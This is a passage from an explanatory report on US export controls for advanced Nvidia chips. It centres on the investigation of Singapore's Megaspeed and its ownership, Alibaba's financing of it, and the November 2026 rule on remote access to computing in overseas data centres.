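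Singapore has also struggled to get information from the United States. Its police needed records from Super Micro, and say the company gave limited cooperation. They raised this with US officials on 7 July 2025 and repeated the request to the Justice Department and the FBI several times from September. CNA reports that they had still received little by November 2026. Separately, Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs said in a parliamentary answer, *Investigating breaches of other countries’ export controls* (2026), that the United States had not approached Singapore with information about any Singapore parties to the scheme described in its March 2026 Super Micro indictment.

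CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions* reports that Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital development minister, declined to speculate about the reasons but acknowledged that law enforcement agencies often have grounds for withholding information. American prosecutors charged Super Micro's co-founder eight months after the July meeting, so they may have been protecting their own case. Each government lacked documents that another held or could demand. Singapore wanted supplier records from the United States and shipping information from Malaysia. Malaysia has asked the United States for a list of buyers, and the United States has asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment.

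These governments also have commercial reasons to show that they are acting. Teo points out that about 6,000 American companies operate in Singapore, and she wants legitimate businesses to keep "trusted access" to AI hardware. Malaysia has approved more than a hundred data-centre projects, most of which would be worth little without American chips. Taiwan's manufacturers depend on orders from American chip designers. These interests can give officials a motive to prosecute flagrant cases, to protect their country's reputation, but also a motive not to scrutinise large investors too closely. The prosecutions so far can't show which motive is stronger, because they concern resellers and employees rather than major data-centre owners.

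The Business Times commentary *The opportunity for Singapore in tighter export controls* describes past enforcement in Singapore and its neighbours as relatively inconsistent, with much left to companies. It says that under the US rule of November 2026, a Singapore buyer needs a BIS licence before it resells controlled products, even to another company in Singapore. A sale like Aperia International's to Superphi would now need a licence. Singapore still wouldn't enforce that requirement, but a reseller that ignored it would break US law at the first resale rather than when the servers left for China.

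Singapore's government has offered practical help. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on 24 November that Singapore and America were working out a way for America to "do its own enforcement", according to The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*. His deputy, Gan Kim Yong, said three days later that Singapore was reviewing its rules and monitoring, but that it couldn't investigate in other countries and needed evidence from them, according to the newspaper's *Singapore has not confirmed reports of Nvidia shipment halts* (2026).

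Wong says in The Straits Times' *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* that the government knows exactly how data centres in Singapore deploy their chips, and that it can help American officials check. But most of the chips that Nvidia bills to Singapore never arrive there. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that Malaysia is still trying to establish whether servers imported by Speedmatrix, a subsidiary of the Singapore company Megaspeed, left the country, and that neither its inquiry nor Singapore's has found that hardware reached China. By the time of that report, 20 months had passed since Shanmugam first asked where the servers had gone.

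## The Megaspeed case

Speedmatrix belongs to Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips and rents out their computing power. Megaspeed had no revenue in 2023, but by December 2025 Bloomberg was calling it the largest buyer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia. The United States, Singapore and Malaysia are investigating it, and much of the dispute is about who owns it.

The location of the headquarters of Megaspeed's ultimate parent matters even if every chip is still in Malaysia. If the parent is headquartered in China, sellers have needed a licence for every advanced chip they supplied to Megaspeed since the headquarters test began in October 2023. If it is headquartered elsewhere, most of those sales were probably lawful, unless the chips went on to China or Megaspeed bought them on behalf of a Chinese company. US officials have looked into both Megaspeed's ownership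 and possible shipments to China, according to UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*.

### From 7Road to Swiftdata

Megaspeed began as the Singapore arm of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company. It was founded in 2015 as 7Road International and took its present name in March 2023, according to Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026).

*Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* (Shilov) describes 7Road as a gaming and cloud-computing firm with state investors. Senator Tom Cotton called it "Chinese government-owned" in an October 2025 letter asking the Commerce Department to investigate Megaspeed (Senator Cotton's office, 2025). The second claim is stronger, because a state fund can hold a small stake in a company without controlling it. Either description is relevant to Megaspeed's present ownership only if 7Road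 kept an interest after the separation.

Singapore's company register has listed two owners since then. The first was Huang Le Limited. Alice Huang, whose Chinese name is Huang Le, was a director and the managing director of Megaspeed from March to November 2023. That November, a new Singapore company, Swiftdata, took ownership of all 10 million shares, according to The Straits Times' *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm*.

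Thairath Online points out that the separation from 7Road came five months after the first US chip controls. But those controls restricted shipments to China, and the headquarters test for Chinese parents didn't exist yet. The timing of the second ownership change looks more suspicious. BIS announced the test on 17 October 2023, and Swiftdata was created the same month and took over Megaspeed in November. But 7Road had already left the register, so the new rule would have given Megaspeed a reason to change owners again only if Huang Le Limited, or someone behind it, might also have counted as Chinese.

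### Where the register stops

An investigator who has only the name on a purchase order can start by searching the Singapore register for Megaspeed. The entry gives the company's former name, shareholder, officers, registered address and accounts. The former name leads to 7Road, and the shareholder's to Swiftdata.

The investigator then runs the same search on Swiftdata. Tan Yong Pong is the only director of both Swiftdata and Megaspeed, and Khloe Ng Wei Shi is the secretary of both. Tan joined Swiftdata's board on 31 October 2023 and Megaspeed's less than two weeks later. Tan and Ng are Singapore citizens.

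This still doesn't identify an owner. A director manages a company and a secretary handles its official paperwork, but neither has to own any shares. The investigator has to find Swiftdata's shareholders, then the shareholders of any companies among them, and so on until the search reaches people. Even a person found this way may be a *nominee*, who holds shares for someone else under a private agreement. The accounts in The Straits Times and Khaleej Times name Swiftdata's officers but don't identify its owners.

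Addresses can provide other leads. In April 2026 Swiftdata moved its registered address to a unit in Midview City, a business complex. When a reporter visited in November, the co-founder of an interior design firm said his firm had been the unit's only occupant for more than four years and he had never heard of Swiftdata or Megaspeed. But the register also lists Ng as the design firm's secretary. She may have used one client's address for another, which would be careless but wouldn't show that anyone in China owns Swiftdata.

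Reporters have also failed to find Tan. A relative said in October 2025 that he was believed to be in China, according to The Business Times' *与Nvidia有关联的Megaspeed公司所有者Swiftdata，其注册地址竟是一家室内设计公司*. A seller has good reason to ask who really gives the instructions when a director can't be reached, although his absence isn't evidence of who owns the shares.

The register may also not have shown who was in charge. It shows Huang stopped being a director in November 2023, but US officials interviewed her as Megaspeed's chief executive in June 2025, and the company says she left on 30 August that year. The entries could be accurate, since a chief executive doesn't have to be a director, but a seller who relied on them would have thought she had left the company about 19 months before that interview. In February 2026, Singapore barred her from returning for giving investigators inaccurate information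 about her role at Megaspeed, according to CNA's *Malaysia says probing Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion*.

Press reports have linked Huang to Chinese intelligence. Reuters couldn't verify the links, China denies them, and Singapore says it never investigated her for espionage. Even if the links were real, they wouldn't by themselves show who owned Megaspeed.

### What C4ADS adds

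*Covert Compute*, published in September by the Washington research group C4ADS (2026), investigates Megaspeed's ownership further. It describes a "web of ultimate beneficial owners that may have ties" to China. The report combines Chinese government records, trade data from Southeast Asia and corporate records, mostly to trace chips that reached China by other routes.

The finding is cautious because "ties" could cover an owner's nationality, a former job at 7Road, a shared investment or regular instructions from a Chinese company, and only the last of these would be strong evidence of control. The headquarters test depends on where the ultimate parent company is based, not where its owners come from, so it might not cover a company owned by a Chinese citizen but actually run from Singapore. To show a breach, investigators would have to find a parent company headquartered in China or show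 that Megaspeed itself was actually run from there.

Nvidia said in December 2025 that Megaspeed was fully owned and operated outside China and had no Chinese shareholders. Even if C4ADS is right, the shareholders on record could all be non-Chinese, because a Singaporean shareholder can have Chinese ties or hold shares for someone else. Nvidia's claim that the company is operated outside China would be harder to reconcile with instructions from a Chinese parent. Neither statement proves who the ultimate parent is.

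Aaron Bartnick, who worked on technology security in the Biden administration, said Megaspeed raised "many red flags", including its owners, according to *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, World Trade Scanner's copy of the October 2025 New York Times report. A seller could have seen the red flags too, since by the end of 2023 the register showed a former Chinese parent, two changes of owner in eight months and a holding company only weeks old. BIS expects sellers to resolve such warning signs before shipping anything, but a seller could do that by obtaining convincing ownership papers.

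### Alibaba's money

Megaspeed's financial records show more clearly than its share register who funded its growth. At the end of 2023, Megaspeed had assets of $32.9 million and liabilities of $22.9 million, which left about $10 million for its shareholder. A year later, its assets and liabilities were each close to $3 billion, and it had made a loss of $20 million. That loss was about twice the shareholder's $10 million and would have wiped it out unless Swiftdata put in more money during 2024. Almost all the money behind Megaspeed's assets therefore came from lenders, suppliers or customers.

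The auditors gave the accounts an unqualified opinion, meaning they found no material problem with how the accounts presented the company's finances. Such an opinion does little to help locate chips. The 2024 cash flow statement shows only $844,555 spent on investing activities, compared with assets of $3 billion. The servers may have belonged to subsidiaries, or the assets may have been mostly advance payments for hardware that had not arrived.

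Some of Megaspeed's money came from Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company that belongs to the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Apex's ownership can be traced through its filings, which name its immediate holding company, in the Cayman Islands, and its ultimate holding company, Alibaba Group Holding, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S’pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*. Alibaba Group Holding is also registered in the Cayman Islands, but the headquarters test is based on where a parent is headquartered, so a seller should have treated Apex as Chinese.

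In June 2024 Speedmatrix pledged computer equipment and other assets to Apex to secure its obligations under a contract, and the pledge was still active in November 2026. UA.News cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba subsidiaries lent Megaspeed money that month and that Alibaba remains Megaspeed's largest customer.

Internal Megaspeed documents, which Reuters reviewed, give an idea of the sums. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) describes a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems and an order worth $1.52 billion for 440 systems with Blackwell chips. Both entries amended an agreement under which Megaspeed would supply Apex with computing power. The two amounts work out almost the same per system:

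$2.12 billion ÷ 615 = $3.45 million, and $1.52 billion ÷ 440 = $3.45 million.

If the two entries refer to similar machines, Apex's deposit was about as large as the full value of the order for them. The customer would then have been paying for the hardware before it could use it, and Megaspeed would have risked little of its own money.

In May 2026, the short-seller Culper Research alleged that Alibaba may have channelled billions of dollars through Apex to finance Megaspeed's purchases. Culper had bet that Nvidia's share price would fall, so it stood to gain from an alarming report. The pledge and the internal records support the financing claim but don't show that Alibaba controlled Megaspeed.

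Large customers often pay in advance to reserve scarce equipment, and a customer that has paid billions will want security for its money. Apex's pledge gives it a claim on the equipment if Speedmatrix doesn't meet its obligations, but no right to run Speedmatrix in the meantime. Apex would probably also need a US licence to take the chips. In the earlier invented example, Cedar lent Hazel all its money and chose most of its directors, but nobody has shown that Alibaba chose Megaspeed's director.

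Alibaba's role could matter even if Megaspeed has no Chinese owner, because BIS also applies the headquarters test to chips bought on behalf of a Chinese company. Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links* cites a report by The Information that Nvidia introduced Alibaba to Alice Huang in 2022, before the first controls, with the idea that Alibaba would rent Nvidia hardware from a company that later became Megaspeed. If so, Megaspeed's business was planned with a Chinese customer from the start. But renting to Chinese companies was common and widely accepted at the time, and the internal documents don't show who used the computing power.

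### Imports and the chips that Nvidia saw

Bloomberg used customs data from Malaysia and Indonesia to estimate that Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025. This amounted to about 136,000 chips, more than half of them from the Blackwell generation. Bloomberg also found that these imports far exceeded the number of chips Nvidia had seen at Megaspeed's data centres. The difference is a reason to ask where the other chips are, but it doesn't measure how many went to China.

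Suppose that Alder, the invented Singapore company, imports 1,000 servers and a visitor from the manufacturer counts 400 in its data hall. Another 350 are still in boxes at a warehouse, 150 are in a second hall and 50 have gone back for repair. Then

1,000 − 400 − 350 − 150 − 50 = 50,

so only 50 servers need an explanation. A visitor who didn't know about the warehouse or the second hall would think that 600 were missing.

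Several of these explanations could apply to Megaspeed. According to Crypto News Navigator, it made most of its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025 because the AI Diffusion Rule was due to require permits for Southeast Asia from that date. Any company building a legitimate data centre had the same reason to hurry. Hardware bought that quickly could have gone uninstalled for months for lack of space and power.

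Megaspeed also has data centres in more than one country, so a visit to some of them would miss chips elsewhere. Nanos, Nishball and Patel, in *MegaSpeed*, a review by the research firm SemiAnalysis, say they had been tracking a "massive buildout" by the company across Malaysia. They couldn't get access to test its cloud service. Such difficulty getting access would be strange for a provider seeking new customers, but less so for one that had already promised most of its capacity to Alibaba.

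The customs figures may also contain errors. A server that entered Malaysia and later moved to Indonesia could appear in both countries' data. Imports that arrived after Nvidia's visits would also widen the gap without any chips going missing.

Most of these explanations should become easier to test with time. An uninstalled chip loses value and earns nothing, so an honest company would want to install it quickly. Megaspeed said in November 2026 that it had hired a US law firm to make a full inventory of its chips and check its compliance with export controls, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*. An inventory that matched serial numbers with the manufacturers' sales records could account for much of the gap, and it would be much stronger evidence than a total supplied by Megaspeed.

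Some chips may have moved for an unrelated reason. Bridge Data Centres, owned by the investment firm Bain Capital, removed Megaspeed as a tenant in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Any servers Megaspeed had there would have had to be moved, so an old list of locations could now be wrong even if Megaspeed had kept every chip.

### Why some figures start in 2022

C4ADS dates the $4.6 billion of imports to 2022 through 2025, while The Straits Times says they began with Megaspeed's "founding in 2023". Both attribute the figure to press reports, mainly Bloomberg's, so they are almost certainly describing the same imports.

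The confusion comes from the company's two names. It has been called Megaspeed only since March 2023, but it has existed since 2015, so it could have imported goods in 2022 as 7Road International. The start date probably makes little difference to the total. The company reported no revenue for 2023 and had only $32.9 million in assets at year-end, less than 1% of $4.6 billion. That figure might not include all of its subsidiaries' assets, but nothing in the accounts suggests large purchases before 2024.

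### The American investigation

The US Department of Justice's *JOINT STATEMENT FROM DEPARTMENT OF COMMERCE AND DEPARTMENT OF JUSTICE* (2026), published on 17 November, gives the government's account of the Megaspeed investigation. The Commerce Department says it noticed suspicious activity through its own monitoring and opened an inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officials carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

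On an earlier visit, in September 2024, a BIS official found Nvidia equipment still in its original boxes at a Megaspeed data centre in Malaysia, according to a New York Times report summarised in Tayyar's *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*. Officials worried that someone might ship the boxes elsewhere after the inspection. They also suspected that some chips had already gone to China, but had no conclusive evidence. They passed their concerns to Singapore, Malaysia and Nvidia.

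If both accounts are right, Megaspeed made most of its purchases after officials had become suspicious. The six-week buying rush before 15 May 2025 began in early April, about seven months after the reported visit. Commerce didn't request Nvidia's records until May, when the rush was nearly over or had already ended. Investigators may have needed that time to gather evidence, but the sales continued while they did.

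Singapore police confirmed their own inquiry in October 2025, and by November 2026 it covered Megaspeed and six individuals. The home affairs ministry said companies under investigation had bought servers that passed through Singapore on their way to Malaysia without entering the Singapore market. Police want to know whether the servers then went somewhere other than the destination the companies had declared. A false declaration could be an offence in Singapore.

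### Shipments after the no-sell listing

The New York Times has alleged that Speedmatrix kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after June 2025. The chips included Blackwells and H200s and came through third parties or directly from Nvidia, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Nvidia replied that the Commerce Department had given it permission to ship.

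This reply doesn't dispute that chips arrived. If Nvidia is right about the permission, the shipments may have been lawful, and the Commerce Department would have to explain why it approved them during an investigation. It may have allowed deliveries under existing contracts, or decided there was too little evidence to stop them. The written permission would show which recipient and shipments it covered, and whether it came with conditions.

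Third-party shipments are a different problem because a no-sell list binds only the company that keeps it. A server maker that already has Nvidia chips in stock can still sell them to a listed buyer. Megaspeed's internal records include an $804 million order for systems with Nvidia's GB300 chips from a supplier linked to Inspur, according to *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’* (Stanciuc, 2026). AsiaOne identifies Aivres, Inspur's Californian affiliate, as a supplier to Megaspeed. Nvidia said in December 2026 that it was completing its checks on Aivres and didn't plan to sell to it.

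Nvidia also said that it strictly follows the government's lists of restricted parties. But BIS didn't add Megaspeed or Speedmatrix to the Entity List until November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia decided to stop selling to Megaspeed. A distributor that searched the list during those months would have found neither company.

### Malaysia's inquiry

Speedmatrix rents space in Malaysian data centres and brings in its own servers, which need no import permit. Johari, the trade minister, initially said that his ministry had received no evidence that Speedmatrix had broken Malaysian law. On 13 November 2026 the ministry said that it had "never cleared" Megaspeed or Speedmatrix. It was working with customs to find out whether any of the chips had left Malaysia and, if so, whether the exports were legal (*Miti*, Malaysiakini, 2026).

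The ministry had visited data centres used by Speedmatrix but described these visits as routine monitoring. Officials on such a visit can confirm that servers are present that day, but they can't tell how many the company has imported unless they bring a list of the imports. The visit also doesn't reveal who owns Swiftdata.

Malaysia only began requiring permits to export American AI chips in July 2025, after the six weeks in which Megaspeed made most of its purchases. If Speedmatrix had sent chips abroad in May or June, it wouldn't have needed that permit. It could still have broken Malaysian law by giving customs false information, or US law by re-exporting the chips to China without a licence.

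In December 2026, Johari said the government didn't know who was importing AI chips. This is odd, because a year earlier Bloomberg had used Malaysian customs data to estimate Megaspeed's imports. The customs service and the trade ministry are separate bodies, and a customs entry may not show clearly which chips are inside a server, but outsiders could still use the data to identify one of the biggest importers.

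Malaysia's government has a strong reason to resolve the case. *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports that, according to bankers, about half of the financing deals for upcoming data-centre projects had stalled.

### 240,000 chips and $13.3 billion

The Information has made a larger allegation, involving about 240,000 chips worth at least $7.5 billion. Reuters couldn't verify it, and Megaspeed, Nvidia and Malaysia's prime minister have denied it.

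The Information's figure is 104,000 chips higher than Bloomberg's count of imports. Both could be right if Megaspeed received many more chips after November 2025, or imported them through countries or companies that Bloomberg's data didn't cover. The Information's $7.5 billion for 240,000 chips works out to about $31,000 a chip, and Bloomberg's figures give about $34,000, which is consistent with similar hardware. The similar prices don't corroborate the number of chips, because multiplying a wrong number by a normal price would also give a plausible total.

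The four main figures in the Megaspeed case measure different things, and press accounts sometimes treat all of the company's spending as smuggling. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had bought nearly $2 billion of Nvidia products, which appeared to serve customers in China remotely. A Tom's Hardware headline then said that Megaspeed had allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion of processors.

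| Figure | Source | What it covers | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly $2 billion | The New York Times, October 2025 | Nvidia products that Megaspeed bought | Says nothing by itself about how many chips reached China |
| $4.6 billion, about 136,000 chips | Bloomberg | Imports into Malaysia and Indonesia up to November 2025 | Doesn't show where the chips went after import |
| At least $7.5 billion, about 240,000 chips | The Information | The newest allegation about Megaspeed's chips | Reuters couldn't verify it |
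| $13.3 billion | Reuters, from internal documents | 110 contract approvals in 2024 and 2025 | Includes deposits, loans and amendments, and some deals may not have gone ahead |

The last figure is the largest but may be the least informative about chips. Reuters couldn't establish how many of the contracts Megaspeed carried out or whether anyone had obtained export licences, according to Vedomosti's *Reuters* (2026). The total could count the same money twice if a customer paid a deposit towards a server order and the company approved both. The $8.7 billion gap between the $13.3 billion of contracts and the $4.6 billion of imports is therefore not a measure of missing hardware. The documents also don't show any hardware reaching China.

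### An Entity List entry without charges

On 23 November 2026, BIS filed its decision to add Megaspeed, Swiftdata, Speedmatrix, Apex and three other companies to the Entity List. It cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that BIS doesn't claim in the rule that any diversion took place. A listing needs only reasonable cause, a far lower standard than for a criminal conviction. But its effects are immediate, and sellers now need a licence to supply any of the seven companies with any item covered by US export rules. BIS will presume that it should refuse applications.

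BIS named Swiftdata as well as its subsidiaries, and it recorded 7Road International as another name for the Singapore and Thai companies. These entries should make it harder for the group to buy under an old name. Megaspeed's 2024 accounts show seven subsidiaries, in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Australia and the United States, but BIS named only four of them. While the Affiliates Rule is suspended, the listing doesn't automatically extend to the other three, although other controls may apply to them.

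Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*. Alibaba promised to use every legal means to defend itself. Megaspeed had already denied illegal transfers in December 2025 and again on 15 November 2026, and says it complies with US export controls. Nvidia said in December 2025 that its internal review had found no evidence of diversion.

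No prosecutor had announced charges against Megaspeed or Speedmatrix by early December 2026. The joint US statement promises action over any criminal conduct that "may have occurred". Investigators have had Nvidia's sales records and an interview with Huang since mid-2025. The long delay may reflect a lack of proof, but export cases often take years, and much of the evidence in this one is in Singapore, Malaysia and possibly China. Prosecutors would need to trace particular chips or shipments to a forbidden place or user to prove diversion. They could prove that Megaspeed had a hidden Chinese parent without tracing any chips, but they would have to trace its ownership or control beyond Swiftdata.

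## Rented computing in overseas data centres

Alibaba could use Megaspeed's chips while they stayed in Malaysia, because its engineers would only have to log in remotely. An inspector who visited the data centre would find every server in place, with serial numbers that matched accurate import papers, but would still not know who was using the machines.

Until recently, data centres and their customers had little legal reason to hide overseas computing rentals. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in January 2009 that selling computing capacity fell outside its rules, and confirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The article concludes that before November 2026, US export controls didn't stop data centres from giving remote access to customers in countries where shipping the chips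 would need a licence.

According to Mondaq, BIS warned in May 2025 that supplying chips to rented data centres to train AI models for Chinese companies was a red flag, because the models might help with weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A foreign company that trained such a model could be added to the Entity List. Sellers therefore had to look into these deals, but BIS hadn't banned rental itself.

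BIS had also proposed customer checks in January 2024. Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule On* (2024) explains that American cloud providers and foreign companies reselling their capacity would have had to identify the beneficial owner of every account. But the proposal didn't cover foreign companies that rented out their own servers, which is how the best-documented rentals to Chinese companies have worked.

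### Three reported rentals

The Wall Street Journal reported the INF Tech arrangement in 2025, and The New York Times reported the other two in late 2026. All three accounts rely heavily on unnamed sources.

| | INF Tech | A201 | YTL's site in Johor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported user | INF Tech of Shanghai | Tencent (planned) | Alibaba |
| Supplier of the computing | Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms company | Bitdeer of Singapore | Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary |
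| Owner of the chips | Indosat | Not public | Megaspeed group |
| Chips | 2,304 Blackwell chips, bought for about $100 million | No count; servers worth hundreds of millions of dollars | No count for this site |
| Contract | INF Tech signed it; full terms not public | Not public | Alibaba allegedly promised to be a customer, which helped Megaspeed raise money |

The startup INF Tech develops AI for finance and health. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* summarises the Journal's investigation. Aivres, the Californian server maker linked to Inspur, reportedly found INF as a customer for Indosat before selling Indosat 32 racks of 72 chips each, or 2,304 chips in total. The racks were in Indosat's Jakarta data centre by October 2025.

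PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* describes the chips as having "made their way to China", but they were installed in Jakarta, and INF only got access to them. PC Gamer also reports that Inspur owns a third of Aivres's parent company, which would make Aivres an affiliate of Inspur rather than a majority-owned subsidiary.

The companies in this deal apparently knew who the user would be, since INF signed in its own name. Neither INF nor Indosat was on the Entity List, and lawyers considered the arrangement legal. INF says it does no military research and complies with US export controls, and Nvidia says it vetted its partners before they received shipments. Representatives of Fudan University in Shanghai, where INF's founder heads an AI institute, reportedly took part in the negotiations. Only INF signed, so the signature doesn't show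 whether university researchers also used the servers.

The evidence on A201 is thinner because the data centre, in southern Malaysia, isn't due to open until 2027 and plans can change. The New York Times text in Business Standard's *Nvidia row* refers to the customer only as "a Chinese tech giant". One source named Tencent, according to Hindustan Times' *Howard Lutnick pushed for ease in curbs on US AI chips rule*. Neither article gives a number of chips. Indosat paid about $3.1 million a rack, so if A201 had $200 million of similar racks, that would be roughly 64 racks, or 4,600 chips.

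At the Johor site, some of the evidence comes from outside the companies' paperwork. Infrawatch, an intelligence firm, found systems on the site's network that carried Alibaba's name, including software for monitoring data-centre equipment remotely. *New York Times Alleges Alibaba Used NVIDIA AI Chips*, an article on the Malaysian site Lowyat.NET, reports that five people familiar with the arrangement described it to the newspaper. Alibaba's name on the network is a good lead, but it doesn't show how many chips the company used or what it used them for. Alibaba also runs its own data centres in Johor, so an investigator would have to rule out an innocent connection between the sites.

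YTL called the allegations "speculative and unsubstantiated". It says it provides colocation and doesn't sell computing. That could be true even if the newspaper is right, because Speedmatrix could have served Alibaba from inside YTL's building. YTL would then have known who its tenant was, but not necessarily who the tenant's customers were.

### What section 744.24 requires

Under the November 2026 rule, it matters who uses the computing power as well as who receives the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) belongs to the Commerce Department, but its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule. WilmerHale takes this unusual authorship as a sign of disagreement within the government. The New York Times had reported that Commerce Secretary Howard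 Lutnick was resisting tighter limits. It also reported that Bitdeer was a client of Cantor Fitzgerald, the financial firm Lutnick used to run, but found no evidence that Cantor's business had influenced him. The Commerce Department says he has complied with his ethics agreements.

The new section 744.24 requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre when the supplier knows that it is giving, or will give, Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP. A company counts as Chinese on the same basis as in the headquarters test. The same limit applies to companies from Macau, Russia, Iran and the other countries under US arms embargoes.

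The requirement applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States, including those that American companies run. It doesn't apply to data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there haven't been exported, as National Law Review points out. A Chinese company can therefore rent American chips in the United States without triggering the requirement.

The rule also covers indirect use. A reseller can't take its Chinese customer outside the rule by signing the data centre contract itself. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule covers customers who train or supply models for Chinese companies. If a Singapore software firm rented servers and trained a model for Cedar, the invented Shenzhen group, the rule would cover that computing even if Cedar never logged in.

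A supplier can have "knowledge" of any of this without being certain, because the term includes awareness of a high probability, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). To show that it lacked knowledge, the supplier has to obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers. Those checks must cover whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer.

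If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes the supplier knew, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before going ahead. Most Malaysian operators have confidentiality agreements with their clients, and an operator that cites one to refuse to answer a supplier's questions may now be unable to buy chips.

The ownership checks go further than the headquarters test. In the earlier invented example, Cedar owned 49% of Hazel and made Hazel's decisions, while a Malaysian investor held the other 51%. A data centre serving Hazel would have to report Cedar's stake and control, even if lawyers disagreed about which owner was the ultimate parent. BIS says it wants to stop companies from avoiding the rule through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs".

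An operator's duties continue after delivery. If it buys chips for local customers and later rents enough of them to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country, which needs authorisation. National Law Review (2026) explains that a supplier shipping without a licence must warn the recipient of this requirement. WilmerHale reads the requirement as applying to anyone who possesses the hardware or is responsible for it, including an operator that had no part in importing it. YTL, however, says the rule won't affect its colocation business. Whether it does may depend on whether a landlord "possesses" servers that its tenant owns and runs.

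Data centres that already exceed the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November 2026, to obtain a licence to continue. BIS decides applications case by case. WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't specify which prohibition such a licence would lift, which leaves the operator's legal position unclear if BIS hasn't decided by the deadline.

There is an exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that shops and social media companies use to rank or suggest products and content. The data centre must provide the computing only for that purpose, the supplier must report the arrangement to BIS, and the system must not generate new content. The exception is hard to police because the same servers could rank videos one week and train a language model the next. An inspector could tell the difference only from reliable records of what the servers had run.

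### How much computing the limit allows

National Law Review puts the TPP of an H100 at 15,832. The limit is therefore

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96,

so access to 758 H100s exceeds it. That is 95 servers with eight chips each. With newer hardware, a Chinese customer reaches the limit sooner. Five racks of the kind Indosat bought, or four racks with Nvidia's later GB300 chips, are enough.

Each of Indosat's racks has a TPP of about 2.59 million, so INF's arrangement comes to

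32 × 2,592,000 = 82.9 million TPP,

or nearly seven times the limit. If INF still uses all the racks, Indosat needs a licence to continue. A201 would exceed the limit even if Tencent used only a tenth of the 64 racks in the rough estimate above.

The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy 26.9 million TPP of chips a year without a licence, more than twice the new limit. But the new limit applies to access rather than purchases.

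TPP measures the speed of the chips, not how long a customer uses them. A Chinese company that rents 700 H100s for a year stays below the limit, so it needs no licence under this section, and it gets about 6.1 million chip-hours of computing. If it rents 1,000 for a month, it exceeds the limit but gets only about 730,000 chip-hours, about an eighth as much. A limit on speed makes sense if the main worry is a very large training run, which needs many chips at once, but it does less to restrict a company that runs smaller jobs all year.

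Katten and WilmerHale also differ on whose access an operator has to add together. Katten describes the limit as applying to computing for "a" restricted company, while WilmerHale describes a total for all such companies at a site. Suppose ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s in one data centre. Together they have access to 15.8 million TPP, which is over the limit, but each has only 1.6 million. If WilmerHale's description is right, the operator needs to know only which customers are Chinese. If the limit applies to each company separately, the operator also needs to know which customers belong to the same group.

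### Whether rental was already restricted

The Bureau of Industry and Security claims that some of this rental has needed a licence since 17 November 2023, when the headquarters test in its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) took effect. The claim depends on reading the test broadly enough to cover any data centre where a Chinese company remotely uses more than half of the computing power.

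Few people in the industry seem to have understood the test that way. BIS's 2009 and 2014 advice had suggested the opposite. Its May 2025 warning about training models for Chinese companies would also have been an odd way to describe deals that already needed a licence. WilmerHale adds that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its powers to cloud computing, apparently because BIS thought it needed a change in the law. Congress hasn't passed the bill. The New York Times called the A201 plan legal shortly before BIS published its interpretation.

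According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), BIS's retreat from the AI Diffusion Rule left it unclear whether the 2023 test still covered even direct sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026 to confirm that it did.

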